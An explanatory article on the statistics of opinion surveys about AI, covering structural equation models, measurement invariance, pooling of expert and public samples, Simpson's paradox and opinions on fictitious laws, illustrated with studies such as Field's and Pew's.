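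The adults came from Lucid, an opt-in platform with quotas for age, gender, race and region. The technology workers were taking an online master's course at Georgia Tech, mostly in computer science, and received extra credit for answering. The researchers call them experts, but only 12% worked directly in AI, and 64% worked in software or other areas of computing.

### Four values and two kinds of benefit

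The main hypothesis comes from the cultural theory of risk, in which people judge a technology partly by the kind of society they want. Individualists think people should look after themselves without interference, so they can be expected to resist regulation. Egalitarians want less inequality between groups and have been wary of many earlier technologies. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues added two traits, general risk aversion and skepticism about technology. They also expected views on using and governing AI to depend on whether people thought AI would benefit them personally or society as a whole.

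The questionnaire had four items for each of the four values. The techno-skepticism items included "I feel uncomfortable about new technologies" and a statement that new technologies are more about profits than improving people's lives. Any single answer is partly noise, because people misread a word or click in haste, and noise makes relationships look weaker than they are. If the true correlation between skepticism and support for regulation were 0.50 and 36% of the variation in the skepticism score were noise, the observed correlation would be 0.50 × √0.64, or 0.40. With four items per value, an analyst can estimate the noise and correct for it.

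Only one item measured each of the five outcomes. Respondents said whether AI would benefit them, whether it would benefit society, whether it should be used, whether it should be "carefully managed", and whether it should be "regulated by the government".

### The model in one equation

A structural equation model has two parts. In the measurement part, the analyst treats techno-skepticism as something nobody can observe directly and infers it from what a person's four answers have in common. In the structural part, she links the inferred values to the outcomes. For support for government regulation, the structural part comes down to one equation:

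$$\begin{aligned}\text{regulation} ={}& b_1\,\text{individualism} + b_2\,\text{egalitarianism} + b_3\,\text{risk aversion} + b_4\,\text{skepticism}\\ &+ b_5\,\text{benefit to self} + b_6\,\text{benefit to society} + \text{demographics} + e\end{aligned}$$

Each *b* is the change in support associated with a one-unit increase in its predictor when the other predictors stay the same, and *e* is the part of support that the predictors don't explain. Benefit has its own equations, with values and demographics as predictors, so a value can be linked to support directly or through the benefits a person expects. The analyst chooses the coefficients that best reproduce the correlations among all the answers.

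O'Shaughnessy and colleagues fitted the full model only to the public's answers because there were too few technology workers. Its fit was acceptable, at 0.903 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.90 is a common minimum. Removing the paths from the four values lowered the score to 0.822, and removing only those from benefit to support lowered it to 0.882.

### Benefit predicted use, and values predicted regulation

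The coefficient of determination, or R², is the share of variation in an answer that the predictors account for. Comparing R² across the three versions of the model roughly indicates how much each set of predictors matters.

| AI should be… | Full model | Without values | Without paths from benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used | 47% | 46% | 77% |
| Carefully managed | 24% | 9% | 22% |
| Regulated by the government | 20% | 8% | 19% |

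Removing the values from the model cuts the explained variation in support for regulation by more than half, while removing expected benefit cuts it by about one percentage point. People who expect to gain from AI are much more likely to want it used, but this expectation only weakly predicts whether they want it regulated.

The 77% shows why such comparisons need care, since removing a predictor shouldn't improve the explanation. Without a direct link between benefit and use, their close correlation has to be explained through values and demographics, which probably makes those factors look more important than they are. The same problem could hide some of benefit's role in the other two rows. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also advise caution about the R² for use, because the model reproduced the spread of those answers poorly.

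Even the full model explains only a fifth of the variation in support for regulation. Some of the characteristics that predicted more enthusiasm for AI also predicted more support for regulating it. Older and more conservative people were less keen both on using AI and on the government regulating it. People in cities and people with higher incomes expected more personal benefit from AI and were also more likely to want regulation.

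Egalitarianism and risk aversion predicted more support for using AI, contradicting earlier research that usually linked both to wariness of new technology. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may expect automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies.

Acquiescence bias is another possible explanation. The original scale for individualism and egalitarianism included reversed items, but these made it unreliable in two pilot surveys, so the researchers kept only the positively worded ones. People who tend to agree with any statement would therefore score high on both values, and perhaps on support for AI too. The two values are usually negatively correlated, but this correlation was much weaker in the public sample than among the technology workers. When the researchers removed inattentive respondents, the public's result moved much closer to the workers'.

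There is also evidence against this explanation. Removing inattentive respondents changed most of the other results only slightly, and techno-skepticism predicted less support for AI even though its items were also all worded in the same direction. But attentive people may still tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, so these results don't rule the explanation out.

### Six applications

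O'Shaughnessy and colleagues repeated the five outcome items for six applications: predictive policing, automation of work, medical diagnosis, self-driving cars, personalized content and autonomous weapons. Respondents first read two sentences about the benefits and concerns of each application. Members of the public judged three of the six, and the technology workers judged all of them.

The technology workers were 1.17 points more favorable than the public to the use of AI in general on a five-point scale, and 0.28 points more favorable to managing it carefully. The groups differed by only 0.02 points on government regulation of AI in general, but the technology workers were much more likely than the public to want the government to regulate predictive policing and autonomous weapons.

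The public's answers varied little between applications, even among attentive respondents. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues take this as a sign that the public's views are less nuanced. The survey design may have contributed, though, since people who rate six applications have more opportunity to contrast them than people who rate three.

The ratings of specific applications also allowed a rough test of whether people who build AI convince themselves that it does good. The technology workers rated AI as more beneficial to society than the public did, by 0.82 points for AI in general and 1.29 points for self-driving cars. But they rated recommendation systems, which are very profitable, 0.16 points lower than the public did. This is only weak evidence against the theory of self-interest, because few of these workers are likely to have earned a living from recommendation systems.

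### When one item means something else to technology workers

Comparing the two groups' values requires measurement invariance, meaning that the items measure the same thing in the same way in each group. For example, a retired teacher who agrees that technology is more about profits than about people's lives is probably expressing distrust, but a programmer may agree because her employer chooses projects that way, and feel quite comfortable with the result.

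Suppose a member of the public with moderate skepticism answers 3 out of 5 on all four items, for an average of 3. A technology worker with the same skepticism answers 3 on three items and 4 on the one about profits, for an average of 3.25, only because she reads that item differently. If one more unit of skepticism still raises all four answers by one point in both groups, the relationship between skepticism and other attitudes is unaffected, because every worker's score is too high by the same amount.

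Now suppose that technology workers answer 4 on the profit item whatever their level of skepticism. One more unit of skepticism then raises a worker's average by only 0.75 points, compared with a full point for the public. If that extra unit raises support for regulation by 0.30 points in both groups, the analyst will find a coefficient of 0.30 for the public and 0.40 for the workers (0.30 divided by 0.75). She might conclude that skepticism has a larger effect on technology workers' support, even though the whole difference comes from the profit item.

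The general form of a measurement equation shows what has to match:

$$\text{answer} = \text{intercept} + \text{loading} \times \text{skepticism} + \text{noise}$$

An item's loading is how strongly answers to it respond to the underlying attitude, and its intercept is the expected answer when that attitude is zero. To compare relationships across two groups, researchers need the same items to measure the same concept in both, with equal loadings. To compare averages, they also need equal intercepts. If only one item doesn't meet these conditions, they can let its loading or intercept differ between the groups and rely on the other items.

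O'Shaughnessy and colleagues fitted the measurement part of their model to each group separately and found an adequate-to-good fit, with similar loadings. This gives informal support for comparing relationships between variables across the groups, but they report no formal test of equal loadings or intercepts. The finding that the technology workers were about half a standard deviation less skeptical of technology therefore assumes that the questions worked the same way in both groups. The 0.02-point gap on regulation depends on the same assumption, which can't be tested with a single item. As in Pew's surveys, the two groups may have had different rules in mind.

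### Trust and perceived risk

Perceived risk might predict support for regulation, although perceived benefit hardly did. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) studied perceived risk together with trust, using a nationally representative US survey from 2023. It separated softer measures, such as slowing AI development, from stronger ones, such as banning advanced systems.

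They predicted that people who trust the government would favor both kinds of measure because they expect the rules to work, and that people who trust AI companies or the technology itself would oppose both because they see less need for rules. The results broadly fitted these predictions. Trust in government and perceived risk each predicted more support for slowing and for banning AI, while people with more trust in companies and in AI supported restrictions less.

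Bullock and colleagues describe trust in government and perceived risk as significant predictors, but a statistically significant predictor can be weak. In a simple random sample of 1,000 people, a correlation of 0.062 is significant at the usual 5% level, yet it accounts for only 0.4% of the variation. A minister deciding whether to build trust before proposing a ban needs to know the size of the coefficient.

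### Three other ways to get the same correlation

Bullock and colleagues hypothesize that trust affects support for policy, but the influence could also run the other way. For example, a man who opposes a ban because he relies on a chatbot at work may come to trust the company behind it. A correlation from a single survey can't show which attitude came first. *Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) also leaves the direction uncertain. It found that Americans' concern about AI was associated with whether they had used a chatbot. Using one may change how worried people are, or worry may keep people from trying one.

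O'Shaughnessy and colleagues reduced this problem by focusing on values, which people mostly hold before they form views about AI. They also asked about values before mentioning AI, so that thinking about AI could not affect the answers. Their assumption that perceived benefit influences support, and never the reverse, is harder to defend, because someone who already likes using AI may go looking for its benefits. The model's good fit cannot confirm the assumption because, as the researchers acknowledge, a model with different causal paths can imply exactly the same correlations.

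A third factor may also influence both attitudes. Party loyalty, for example, could raise trust in the government of the day and support for its regulations. Analysts can adjust for party if they asked about it, but not for influences they never measured. (Merging the public and technology workers into one sample could create further correlations that exist in neither group.)

Sometimes the predictor and the outcome partly measure the same attitude. By O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' definition, individualists want to limit the government's role, so it would be unsurprising if they objected to AI being "regulated by the government". Similarly, people who say that AI is dangerous and should be slowed may be expressing the same worry in both answers. Such correlations are real and can help forecast who will support a bill, but they explain little about why.

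### Many tests, and what preregistration fixes

The more relationships a model tests, the more are likely to appear significant by chance. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' model has about 86 paths from predictors to outcomes, counting the 12 demographic variables they list. If none of these relationships existed, about four would pass the 5% test. Repeating the analysis for each of the six applications would bring the total to roughly 600 paths and 30 false positives.

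This problem doesn't threaten the main comparisons, because removing the values or benefit worsened the model's fit far more than chance could explain. Isolated surprises are more doubtful, such as the finding that egalitarianism predicted more support for AI weapons among the public but less among technology workers. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues call the comparison of the two groups exploratory, meaning they had not planned it in advance.

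They could make this distinction because they had preregistered the study, publishing their analysis plan and their standards for acceptable fit before they saw the results. Preregistration stops researchers from trying many analyses and presenting the most striking one as their original prediction. It does not correct for reverse causation, overlapping items or an unrepresentative sample.

It is also harder to use with existing data. Bullock and colleagues' survey was two years old when their paper appeared. With any such survey, readers cannot tell without a dated record whether a hypothesis was written before or after the researchers saw the answers.

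Researchers can also demand stronger evidence when they run many tests. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, compared AI researchers with the US public on 80 questions and used a correction that raises each *p*-value according to the number of tests. The public felt more strongly than the researchers that AI systems with subjective experience should behave honestly and fairly, but the correction raised the *p*-value from 0.002 to 0.088, so they did not count the difference as significant. They also explained why they changed one planned analysis of forecasts, and readers could check the change against the preregistration.

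### What random assignment adds

Split-sample experiments avoid both reverse causation and hidden third factors, because they randomly assign the version each person reads. Bullock and colleagues cite work by Heinrich and Witko in which presenting AI as a threat to jobs raised support for regulation among people who knew more about technology.

Dreksler and colleagues ran such an experiment on both of their groups in May 2024. Respondents imagined working at a technology company in 2034 and coming to believe that its largest AI model might have subjective experience, such as the ability to feel pain. A random third read that the company had safeguards to make painful experiences for the AI less likely, another third read that it had none, and the rest read nothing about safeguards. All then rated their support for the project from −2 to +2. These safeguards would protect the AI rather than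 people, so the results are not evidence about support for safety measures as such.

| Safeguards | AI researchers: average | Support the project | US public: average | Support the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 0.52 | 54% | 0.04 | 42% |
| Absent | −0.60 | 22% | −0.70 | 21% |
| Present | 0.54 | 56% | 0.25 | 48% |
| Effect of present over absent | 1.14 | 34 points | 0.95 | 28 points |

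The last row is the cleanest comparison because its two texts differ only in whether the safeguards exist. Saying that they exist, rather than that they don't, raised support by about one point in both groups. But telling people about safeguards made no clear difference compared with saying nothing. Perhaps respondents assumed that a company would have them, or perhaps the reassurance and the reminder that an AI might suffer cancelled each other out.

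These effects are easier to compare between groups than the averages are. Suppose that AI researchers choose "somewhat support" more readily than the public, which adds an amount *d* to all their answers. In the difference between two versions, *d* disappears:

$$(\text{present} + d) - (\text{absent} + d) = \text{present} - \text{absent}$$

The same would happen if people who like AI projects were more likely to answer the survey, provided that the safeguards affected them as much as they would have affected everyone else. This is useful because only 6.2% of invited researchers took part and the public sample came from an opt-in platform.

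The cancellation works only for a constant shift, such as a difference in intercepts. It fails if one group's answers respond more strongly to the same change in opinion (a difference in loadings) or if the groups imagine different safeguards. The results suggest that the groups differed by more than a constant shift, because the gap between them varied across versions. The researchers' average was 0.48 points above the public's when the text did not mention safeguards, but only 0.10 points above it when the safeguards were absent.

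Dreksler and colleagues tested the overall effects of group and version, but they do not report whether the version mattered more to one group. Their published averages and standard deviations allow a rough check. The effect of safeguards being present rather than absent differed between the groups by 0.19 points (95% range −0.15 to 0.53), so they may have reacted equally. The drop from the version that did not mention safeguards to the one where they were absent was 0.38 points larger among the researchers (95% range 0.03 to 0.73). This hints at a real difference, but it is the largest of three possible comparisons and would not be statistically significant after correcting for all three.

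## Analysing different groups as one sample

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked 111 AI professionals what they knew about AI safety research and what they thought of catastrophic risks from AI. People who knew more were less likely to dismiss the risks. But Field calculated this link across safety researchers, academics and industry staff together. Analyzing a mixed sample like this as one group is called pooling, and it can produce a relationship that exists in none of the groups, or hide or reverse one that exists in all of them.

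### Who Field's professionals were

Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, and about 10% answered. Most of those invited had published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Another 100 or so were PhD students, and about 20 were LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship. Field was a member of the fellowship, which also funded the study. The number of safety researchers in the sample therefore depended largely on one fellowship program rather than on how common they are in the profession.

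The paper gives the mix as 66.3% academics, 16.3% industry staff, 9.3% safety researchers and 8.1% others. No division of 111 people produces those percentages, but a split of 86 people into 57, 14, 8 and 7 does. Only 87 people reached the final third of the questionnaire, so Field may know the jobs of only about that many. The safety researchers' average ratings suggest that their group was even smaller than eight. Seven people could produce all nine averages, such as 1.57 and 4.29, but eight could not.

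Respondents rated how well they knew several concepts, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The concepts included scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people) and instrumental convergence (the tendency of AI systems to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goal). Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements about AI. The table shows some of the correlations.

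| Familiarity with… | "Catastrophic risks are generally overstated" | "We can always just turn off our AIs" | "Researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| Scalable oversight | −0.21 | −0.25 | 0.06 |
| Instrumental convergence | −0.23 | −0.30 | 0.09 |

Field overstates these results by describing unfamiliarity as strongly correlated with lower concern. Even the largest correlation, −0.30, accounts for only 9% of the variation in answers. Familiarity was also almost unrelated to whether people thought researchers should be concerned. Field nevertheless suggests that some skepticism about AI safety may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

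### A link that group membership could explain

Field found that 15% of people who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. This difference could easily arise even if that knowledge had no effect.

Suppose a sample of 100 professionals includes 10 safety researchers, all of whom know the concept and none of whom agrees that we can always turn an AI off. Of the other 90 people, 10 know the concept and 80 don't, and 40% of each group agree, so knowing the concept makes no difference among them. But in the whole sample, four of the 20 people who know the concept agree (20%), compared with 32 of the 80 who don't (40%). That is close to Field's result, and in this example the gap comes entirely from including the 10 safety researchers.

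The seven real safety researchers fit this account. Their average for the statement was 1.29 on a scale where 1 means "strongly disagree" and 4 means "agree", so none of them agreed with it. A single "agree" would have made the average at least 1.43. The researchers also presumably knew the terms of their own field.

Field could have addressed this doubt by reporting the correlation among academics alone, who seem to number about 55. If it were also −0.30, the presence of safety researchers could not explain it. But with so few people, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.52 to −0.04, which barely excludes zero. If the correlation among academics were −0.10, the interval would include zero, and the presence of safety researchers could still explain the overall correlation. Even a clear result would not show whether the knowledge or the worry came first.

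Field also ran an experiment that avoids the problem of mixed groups, since random assignment should have given each text a similar mix of professions. Respondents read one of four texts and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts warned about dangerous technology, and the other was a news article that didn't mention artificial general intelligence or existential risk. Opinions barely moved, and Field found no significant difference between the texts. This doesn't support the idea that unfamiliarity causes skepticism, but it is a weak test, because only about 22 people per text completed it and a five-minute excerpt adds little to a reader's knowledge of a field.

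Research on nanotechnology also suggests that knowledge only partly explains why laypeople and experts perceive risks differently. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2007 survey of 375 laypeople and 46 experts in which the difference also reflected people's values.

### What a pooled percentage describes

The problem is larger when a survey combines professionals with the general public, because the two groups often differ more. Pew Research Center kept its experts and its public sample apart in 2024, so its figures can show what pooling would have done. If *w* is the proportion of experts in the combined sample, then

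$$\text{pooled share} = w \times \text{expert share} + (1-w) \times \text{public share}$$

In Pew's surveys, 56% of the 1,013 experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, compared with 17% of the 5,410 other adults. Pooling these samples gives a *w* of 0.158 and a pooled share of 23%. With equal numbers of experts and other adults, the pooled share would be 36.5%. The 17% is an estimate for American adults, and the 56% at least describes the experts who answered. Neither pooled figure describes a real population, because no country has even one AI expert for every five other adults.

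Depending on the share of professionals in the sample, the same question can find that anywhere from 17% to 56% of respondents are optimistic about AI. A majority would be optimistic if professionals made up at least 85% of respondents. Changes in the sample's composition can also create a false trend. If professionals were 30% of a sample one year and 50% the next, optimism would appear to rise from 29% to 36.5% even though nobody had changed their mind.

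For 200 people in an even mix, the usual formula gives 36.5% ± 6.7 points. This margin of error is a fair measure of how much the result would vary if the pollster kept drawing 100 people from each group, but it doesn't measure whether the mix makes sense.

Field's pooled averages similarly depend on who was recruited. Respondents gave the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated an average rating of 3.13, slightly towards agreement. If Field had recruited as many safety researchers as academics and industry staff combined, and each group's average rating had stayed the same, the overall average would have been about 2.45, towards disagreement.

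### How different averages create a correlation

Covariance measures whether two answers go together. It is positive if people who are above average on one tend to be above average on the other. In a mixed sample, it has two parts:

$$\text{Cov}(x,y) = \underbrace{\sum_g w_g\,\text{Cov}_g(x,y)}_{\text{within groups}} + \underbrace{\sum_g w_g\,(\bar{x}_g-\bar{x})(\bar{y}_g-\bar{y})}_{\text{between group averages}}$$

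Here *w* is the share of the sample in group *g*. The first part is the average of the covariances inside the groups, and the second is the covariance of the groups' averages. Researchers who want to know whether people with one attitude also tend to hold another are usually interested in the first part, but the second can be large even if the first is zero.

Pew's two questions about general attitudes show how. The experts were more likely than the public both to expect a positive effect and to be more excited than concerned about AI in daily life (47% against 11%). Suppose that these answers were unrelated inside each group, so that an expert who expected a positive effect was no more likely than any other expert to be excited. With two groups, the second part of the formula simplifies to *w*(1 − *w*) times the two gaps. In an even mix, it is

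$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times (0.56-0.17) \times (0.47-0.11) = 0.0351$$

Dividing by the standard deviations of the two answers in the combined sample turns this into a correlation:

$$r = \frac{0.0351}{\sqrt{0.365 \times 0.635}\;\sqrt{0.29 \times 0.71}} \approx 0.16$$

With 200 respondents, a correlation of 0.16 has a *p*-value of about 0.02. Put another way, 39% of the people who expected a positive effect would be excited, compared with 23% of everyone else. An analyst would probably report that optimism about the country predicts personal excitement, although by assumption it predicts nothing among experts or among the public. (In reality the two answers are surely related in both groups, but the pooled figure can't show how closely.)

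A larger sample makes the problem worse. At Pew's actual sample sizes, the correlation would be only 0.12 because experts make up a smaller part of the total, but with 6,423 people its *p*-value would be far below one in a million. The two answers are correlated in the combined sample, and more data only strengthens the evidence for that correlation.

Researchers who pool data in other fields face the same problem. *Comprehensive analysis of correlation coefficients estimated from pooling heterogeneous microarray data*, a study of methods for gene data, simulated groups with no correlation inside any of them. Changing the averages of just two groups produced pooled correlations from −0.56 to 0.48.

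The formula also gives a rough idea of how much of Field's largest correlation could come from safety researchers. They rated the statement about turning AIs off 1.6 points lower than academics and industry staff did, or about 1.2 standard deviations. They made up about 9% of the three groups. If they were two standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence than the others (an assumed figure), the group difference alone would contribute about

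$$-0.09 \times 0.91 \times 1.2 \times 2 \approx -0.20$$

That is two thirds of the reported −0.30, and the other −0.10 is small enough to be chance in a sample of this size. Field's claim that professionals fall into two worldviews, seeing AI as a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent, also relies on correlations from the pooled sample. Safety researchers rejected all three "tool" statements more than the other groups did, so their answers could have helped create that cluster too.

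### How pooling exaggerates, hides or reverses a relationship

Figures from Pew Research Center (2025) show, without assuming any correlations, how pooling two groups can exaggerate a relationship. Among experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect, a gap of 27 points. Among the public, the figures were 22% and 12%, a gap of 10 points. In an even mix of experts and public, the gap would be 28 points (47% against 19%), larger than in either group. Three quarters of the experts were men, so most men in the pooled sample would be experts and most women would be members of the public. Comparing men with women would therefore partly mean comparing experts with the public.

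Pooling two groups can hide a positive relationship between two answers when one group scores higher on the first and lower on the second. Experts were more likely than the public to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers (62% against 33%), but fewer of them were very worried about job loss (25% against 56%). Within each group, people who expect truckers to lose their jobs are probably a little more worried about job loss than the others. If that correlation were 0.10 in both groups, the correlation in a pooled sample with equal numbers of experts and public would be almost exactly zero. If it were 0.05 in both groups, the pooled correlation would be about −0.05.

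Larger reversals are possible. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 66% of the US public and 41% of AI researchers agreed that governments should immediately regulate AI systems with subjective experience. Suppose that 80 of 100 researchers and 20 of 100 members of the public had read a book on the subject, and that in both groups readers were five percentage points more supportive than non-readers.

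| Support for immediate regulation | Had read a book | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| 100 AI researchers | 42% (of 80) | 37% (of 20) |
| 100 members of the public | 70% (of 20) | 65% (of 80) |
| All 200 | 48% (of 100) | 59% (of 100) |

In each group, people who have read about the issue support regulation more than those who haven't, but in the pooled sample their support is 11 points lower. This is because most of them are researchers, who favor regulation less than other respondents whether or not they have read about it. An official who saw only the pooled result in the bottom row might conclude that informing people about the issue would turn them against regulation.

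Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) illustrates it with simplified figures for graduate admissions at Berkeley. One faculty admitted 97% of women and 91% of men, and the other admitted 33% of women and 20% of men. Yet the overall admission rate was 78% for women and 84% for men, because a larger share of women than men had applied to the faculty that rejected most applicants.

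Kievit and colleagues also cite a simulation in which 1.67% of randomly generated tables with two groups showed a full reversal. The rate could well be higher in surveys that combine groups known to differ. Readers can't be relied on to notice a reversal. In experiments that Kievit and colleagues describe, participants correctly identified that admission rates differed, that application patterns differed and that women were more successful within each school, but they still concluded from the totals that the university discriminated against women.

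### What each remedy does

The simplest remedy is to report each group separately. This removes the between-group part of the covariance, and readers can still compare the groups. However, each group's estimates are less precise, since splitting 200 people into two groups of 100 raises the margin of error from about 7 points to 10.

Very small groups may not support a separate result. Pew Research Center published no separate figures for Black or Hispanic experts or for experts in government, because too few had replied. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and left the smallest of four disciplines, with 10 people, out of its statistical comparisons. By those standards, Field's seven safety researchers are too few for firm conclusions. Field did publish the group's averages, from which readers can work out its size,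 whereas AIPI's polls on SB 1047 reported results for tech workers without saying how many there were.

Reporting groups separately also requires clear boundaries between them. In Bo and colleagues' survey, 77 of the 93 respondents identified with more than one research area, so the results by discipline depend partly on which area each person named as primary. Similarly, an academic who studies AI safety could have chosen either label in Field's survey.

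A second remedy is to keep the sample together but include group membership in the analysis. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does this with country fixed effects, which give each country its own baseline. The model then compares people with others in the same country, so a difference between two countries' averages can't appear as a relationship between attitudes. People who saw AI as a high risk and people who knew more about it were more supportive of regulation. Political ideology and trust in government made no clear difference.

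Separate baselines do not allow for relationships that differ between groups. If conservatives opposed AI regulation in one country and favored it in another, a model with a single coefficient for ideology could report an effect near zero. To detect this, an analyst needs an interaction between group and predictor:

$$\text{support} = b_0 + b_1\,\text{worry} + b_2\,\text{professional} + b_3\,(\text{worry} \times \text{professional}) + e$$

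"Professional" is 1 for professionals and 0 for the public, so the effect of one more unit of worry is *b*₁ among the public and *b*₁ + *b*₃ among professionals. Suppose the true effects are 0.4 for the public and zero for professionals. If the sample were split evenly between the groups and worry varied equally in both, a model without the interaction would give an estimate of about 0.2, which is too low for the public and too high for professionals.

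Detecting an interaction requires a large sample. With two groups of equal size, the margin of error for the difference between their slopes is twice that for a single pooled slope, so measuring the difference with the same precision takes four times as many people. A survey of 200 people will often fail to detect an interaction that matters.

Fixed quotas, such as 100 professionals and 100 members of the public, guarantee a usable number in each group and stop the mix from drifting between surveys. But they don't make the pooled figure meaningful, because it still depends on a ratio that the researcher chose. An even split also makes *w*(1 − *w*) as large as it can be, which maximizes the covariance that comes from differences between group averages. Quotas are best used when each group's results are reported separately.

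Weighting can restore the right proportions if somebody knows what they are. Suppose that professionals are half of 200 respondents but 2% of the population. Each professional then counts as 0.04 of a person and each member of the public as 1.96, and the effective sample size is

$$\frac{(100 \times 0.04 + 100 \times 1.96)^2}{100 \times 0.04^2 + 100 \times 1.96^2} = \frac{40{,}000}{384.3} \approx 104$$

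The 100 interviews with professionals add about as much precision as four more interviews with the public. With Pew's figures, the weighted share who expect a positive effect would be 17.8%, and the correlation produced by group averages would fall from 0.16 to about 0.02. Weighting therefore corrects the estimate for the whole population, but it does so by almost discarding the professionals' answers. That is reasonable when the survey has already been done, but it is a poor way to plan a new one.

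The 2% was also only an assumption, since nobody has definitive population figures for AI experts. Weighting works better for groups whose size is known. In its 2024 survey of the public, Pew Research Center included every panel member who was a Hispanic man, a non-Hispanic Black man or a non-Hispanic Asian adult, and adjusted the weights to correct for their higher chance of selection. This gave it enough people to report results for smaller groups without distorting the national figures.

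### When one sample is defensible

Pooling different groups is not a problem when they appear in roughly the same proportions as in the population being studied. For example, a random sample of American adults includes some machine-learning engineers. Researchers don't need to remove them, because the overall result is meant to describe all American adults.

Pooling is also defensible when the groups give similar answers. Among Pew's respondents, 58% of the public and 56% of the experts worried more about too little regulation than too much, so any mix gives between 56% and 58%. In Field's survey, safety researchers, academics and industry staff all agreed on average that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (4.71, 3.95 and 3.71). The pooled average would therefore show agreement whatever the mix. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports that people in every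 country it covered preferred regulation that put safety ahead of innovation, so the preference isn't a product of combining countries.

When researchers study how answers relate to each other, they can remove differences between the groups' averages before pooling, then compare the pooled result with each group's. *Causal discovery replicates symptomatic and functional interrelations of posttraumatic stress* did this with five studies of patients. The researchers rescaled every measure within each study to have an average of zero, which removed the covariance caused by differences between the studies' averages. The pooled correlations showed mostly the same patterns as those from the separate studies. A survey of AI professionals could do the same with its academics and engineers, if both groups were large enough.

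Researchers have to check whether groups answer similarly on each question. Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between AI researchers' and the public's median forecasts of when AI systems will have subjective experience, but the two groups were 25 points apart on immediate regulation of such systems.

A nonsignificant difference between small groups is not enough to justify pooling them, because it doesn't show that they agree. The same is true of GovAI's comparison of sectors. Given the spread of answers in Field's survey, the average answers of academics and industry staff would have to differ by about 0.7 points on the five-point scale to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If support for a safety measure were really 60% in one group and 40% in another, a survey with 50 people from each would detect the difference only about half the time.

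Bo and colleagues measured how much more useful respondents considered studies with human participants than methods without them, such as automated benchmarks. Compared with sociotechnical researchers, who study how technology and society interact, the preference for human studies was 0.32 points weaker among technical researchers (*p* = 0.017) and 0.24 points weaker among governance researchers (*p* = 0.084). Only the first difference is significant, but the 95% range for the second runs from about 0.51 points weaker to 0.03 points stronger, so the governance difference could be larger than the technical one. Pooling governance researchers with sociotechnical ones because the difference between them was not significant would therefore be a mistake.

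For a sounder test, the researcher first decides how large a difference would matter. If a gap of 10 points between professionals and the public would change the conclusion, the researcher should pool the groups only when the 95% confidence interval for the gap lies within 10 points of zero. When opinion is evenly divided, this requires more than 190 people in each group, even if the two groups' results are identical.

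## Does agreement survive costs, detail and counterarguments?

Reporting professionals and the public separately shows whose answers a percentage describes, but not what those people would accept in practice. People who agree that AI needs rules may oppose a particular rule once they learn what it costs, hear an objection to it or have to choose between it and something else.

### What agreeing with "careful management" rules out

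In early 2023, 91% of 13,350 people in the United States and ten European countries agreed that AI "is a technology that requires careful management", according to *Preliminary Survey Results* by Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues. Zhang and Dafoe put nearly the same statement to Americans in 2018.

Almost anybody can agree that AI needs careful management, because the statement doesn't specify who would manage it, what they would do or who would pay. A campaigner for a ban on advanced AI can agree, and so can an executive who thinks her company already manages AI carefully and needs no new law. The only people who would clearly disagree are those who think AI needs no special care.

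A little arithmetic shows how weak a guide such an item is to any particular policy. Suppose that half the population supports licensing AI developers. Support among the 91% is lowest if everyone in the other 9% is a supporter, and highest if none of them is:

$$\frac{0.50-0.09}{0.91}\approx 45\% \;\le\; \text{support among those who agreed} \;\le\; \frac{0.50}{0.91}\approx 55\%$$

Knowing that a person agrees with careful management therefore changes the estimated chance that she supports licensing by at most five percentage points, up or down.

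Dreksler and colleagues concede in a footnote that the item "invites consent from respondents". They argue that the trend is more informative because the wording stayed the same. American agreement rose from 83% in 2018 (82% by Zhang and Dafoe's own figure) to 91% in 2023, and the share who "totally" agreed rose from 52% to 71%. This is a fair argument, but the share answering "I don't know" fell by six points, so much of the eight-point rise in agreement may have come from people who previously had no view. People can also become more certain of a vague statement without becoming more likely to support a law.

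### Opinions on laws that don't exist

Some of the people who agree may have had no opinion before they were asked. The political scientist Philip Converse raised this problem after American researchers had asked the same people about government policy in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many respondents switched sides between surveys, yet the totals hardly changed, and answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. Converse concluded that many people had no real position and chose more or less at random (Smith, 1981, *Nonattitudes*). Critics blamed vague questions instead, because a person with a steady opinion may still answer them differently each time.

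Other researchers tested this more directly by asking about legislation that few or no respondents could have known about. A team led by George Bishop asked people in the Cincinnati area about an invented law, and 33% took a side. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked about two real but extremely obscure bills in a national survey, and between 26% and 31% gave an opinion.

The share of people who give an opinion on fictitious issues depends heavily on how easy it is to admit ignorance. In one of Bishop's experiments, adding the answer "haven't thought much about this issue" cut that share from 24% to 4%, according to HuffPost's *Beware*. *Opinions on Fictitious Issues* (Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick, 1986) attributes such opinions largely to the pressure people feel to answer. Smith reports that on real issues too, an explicit "don't know" option typically attracts an extra 20 to 25%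 of respondents.

In 2013, HuffPost and YouGov asked Americans online whether Congress should repeal the fictitious "1975 Public Affairs Act". When the screen showed an "unsure" option, only 15% took a side. But when another group read that President Obama wanted to repeal it, 39% of Republicans disagreed, compared with 3% of Democrats. Respondents knew nothing else about the act, so they relied on Obama's position.

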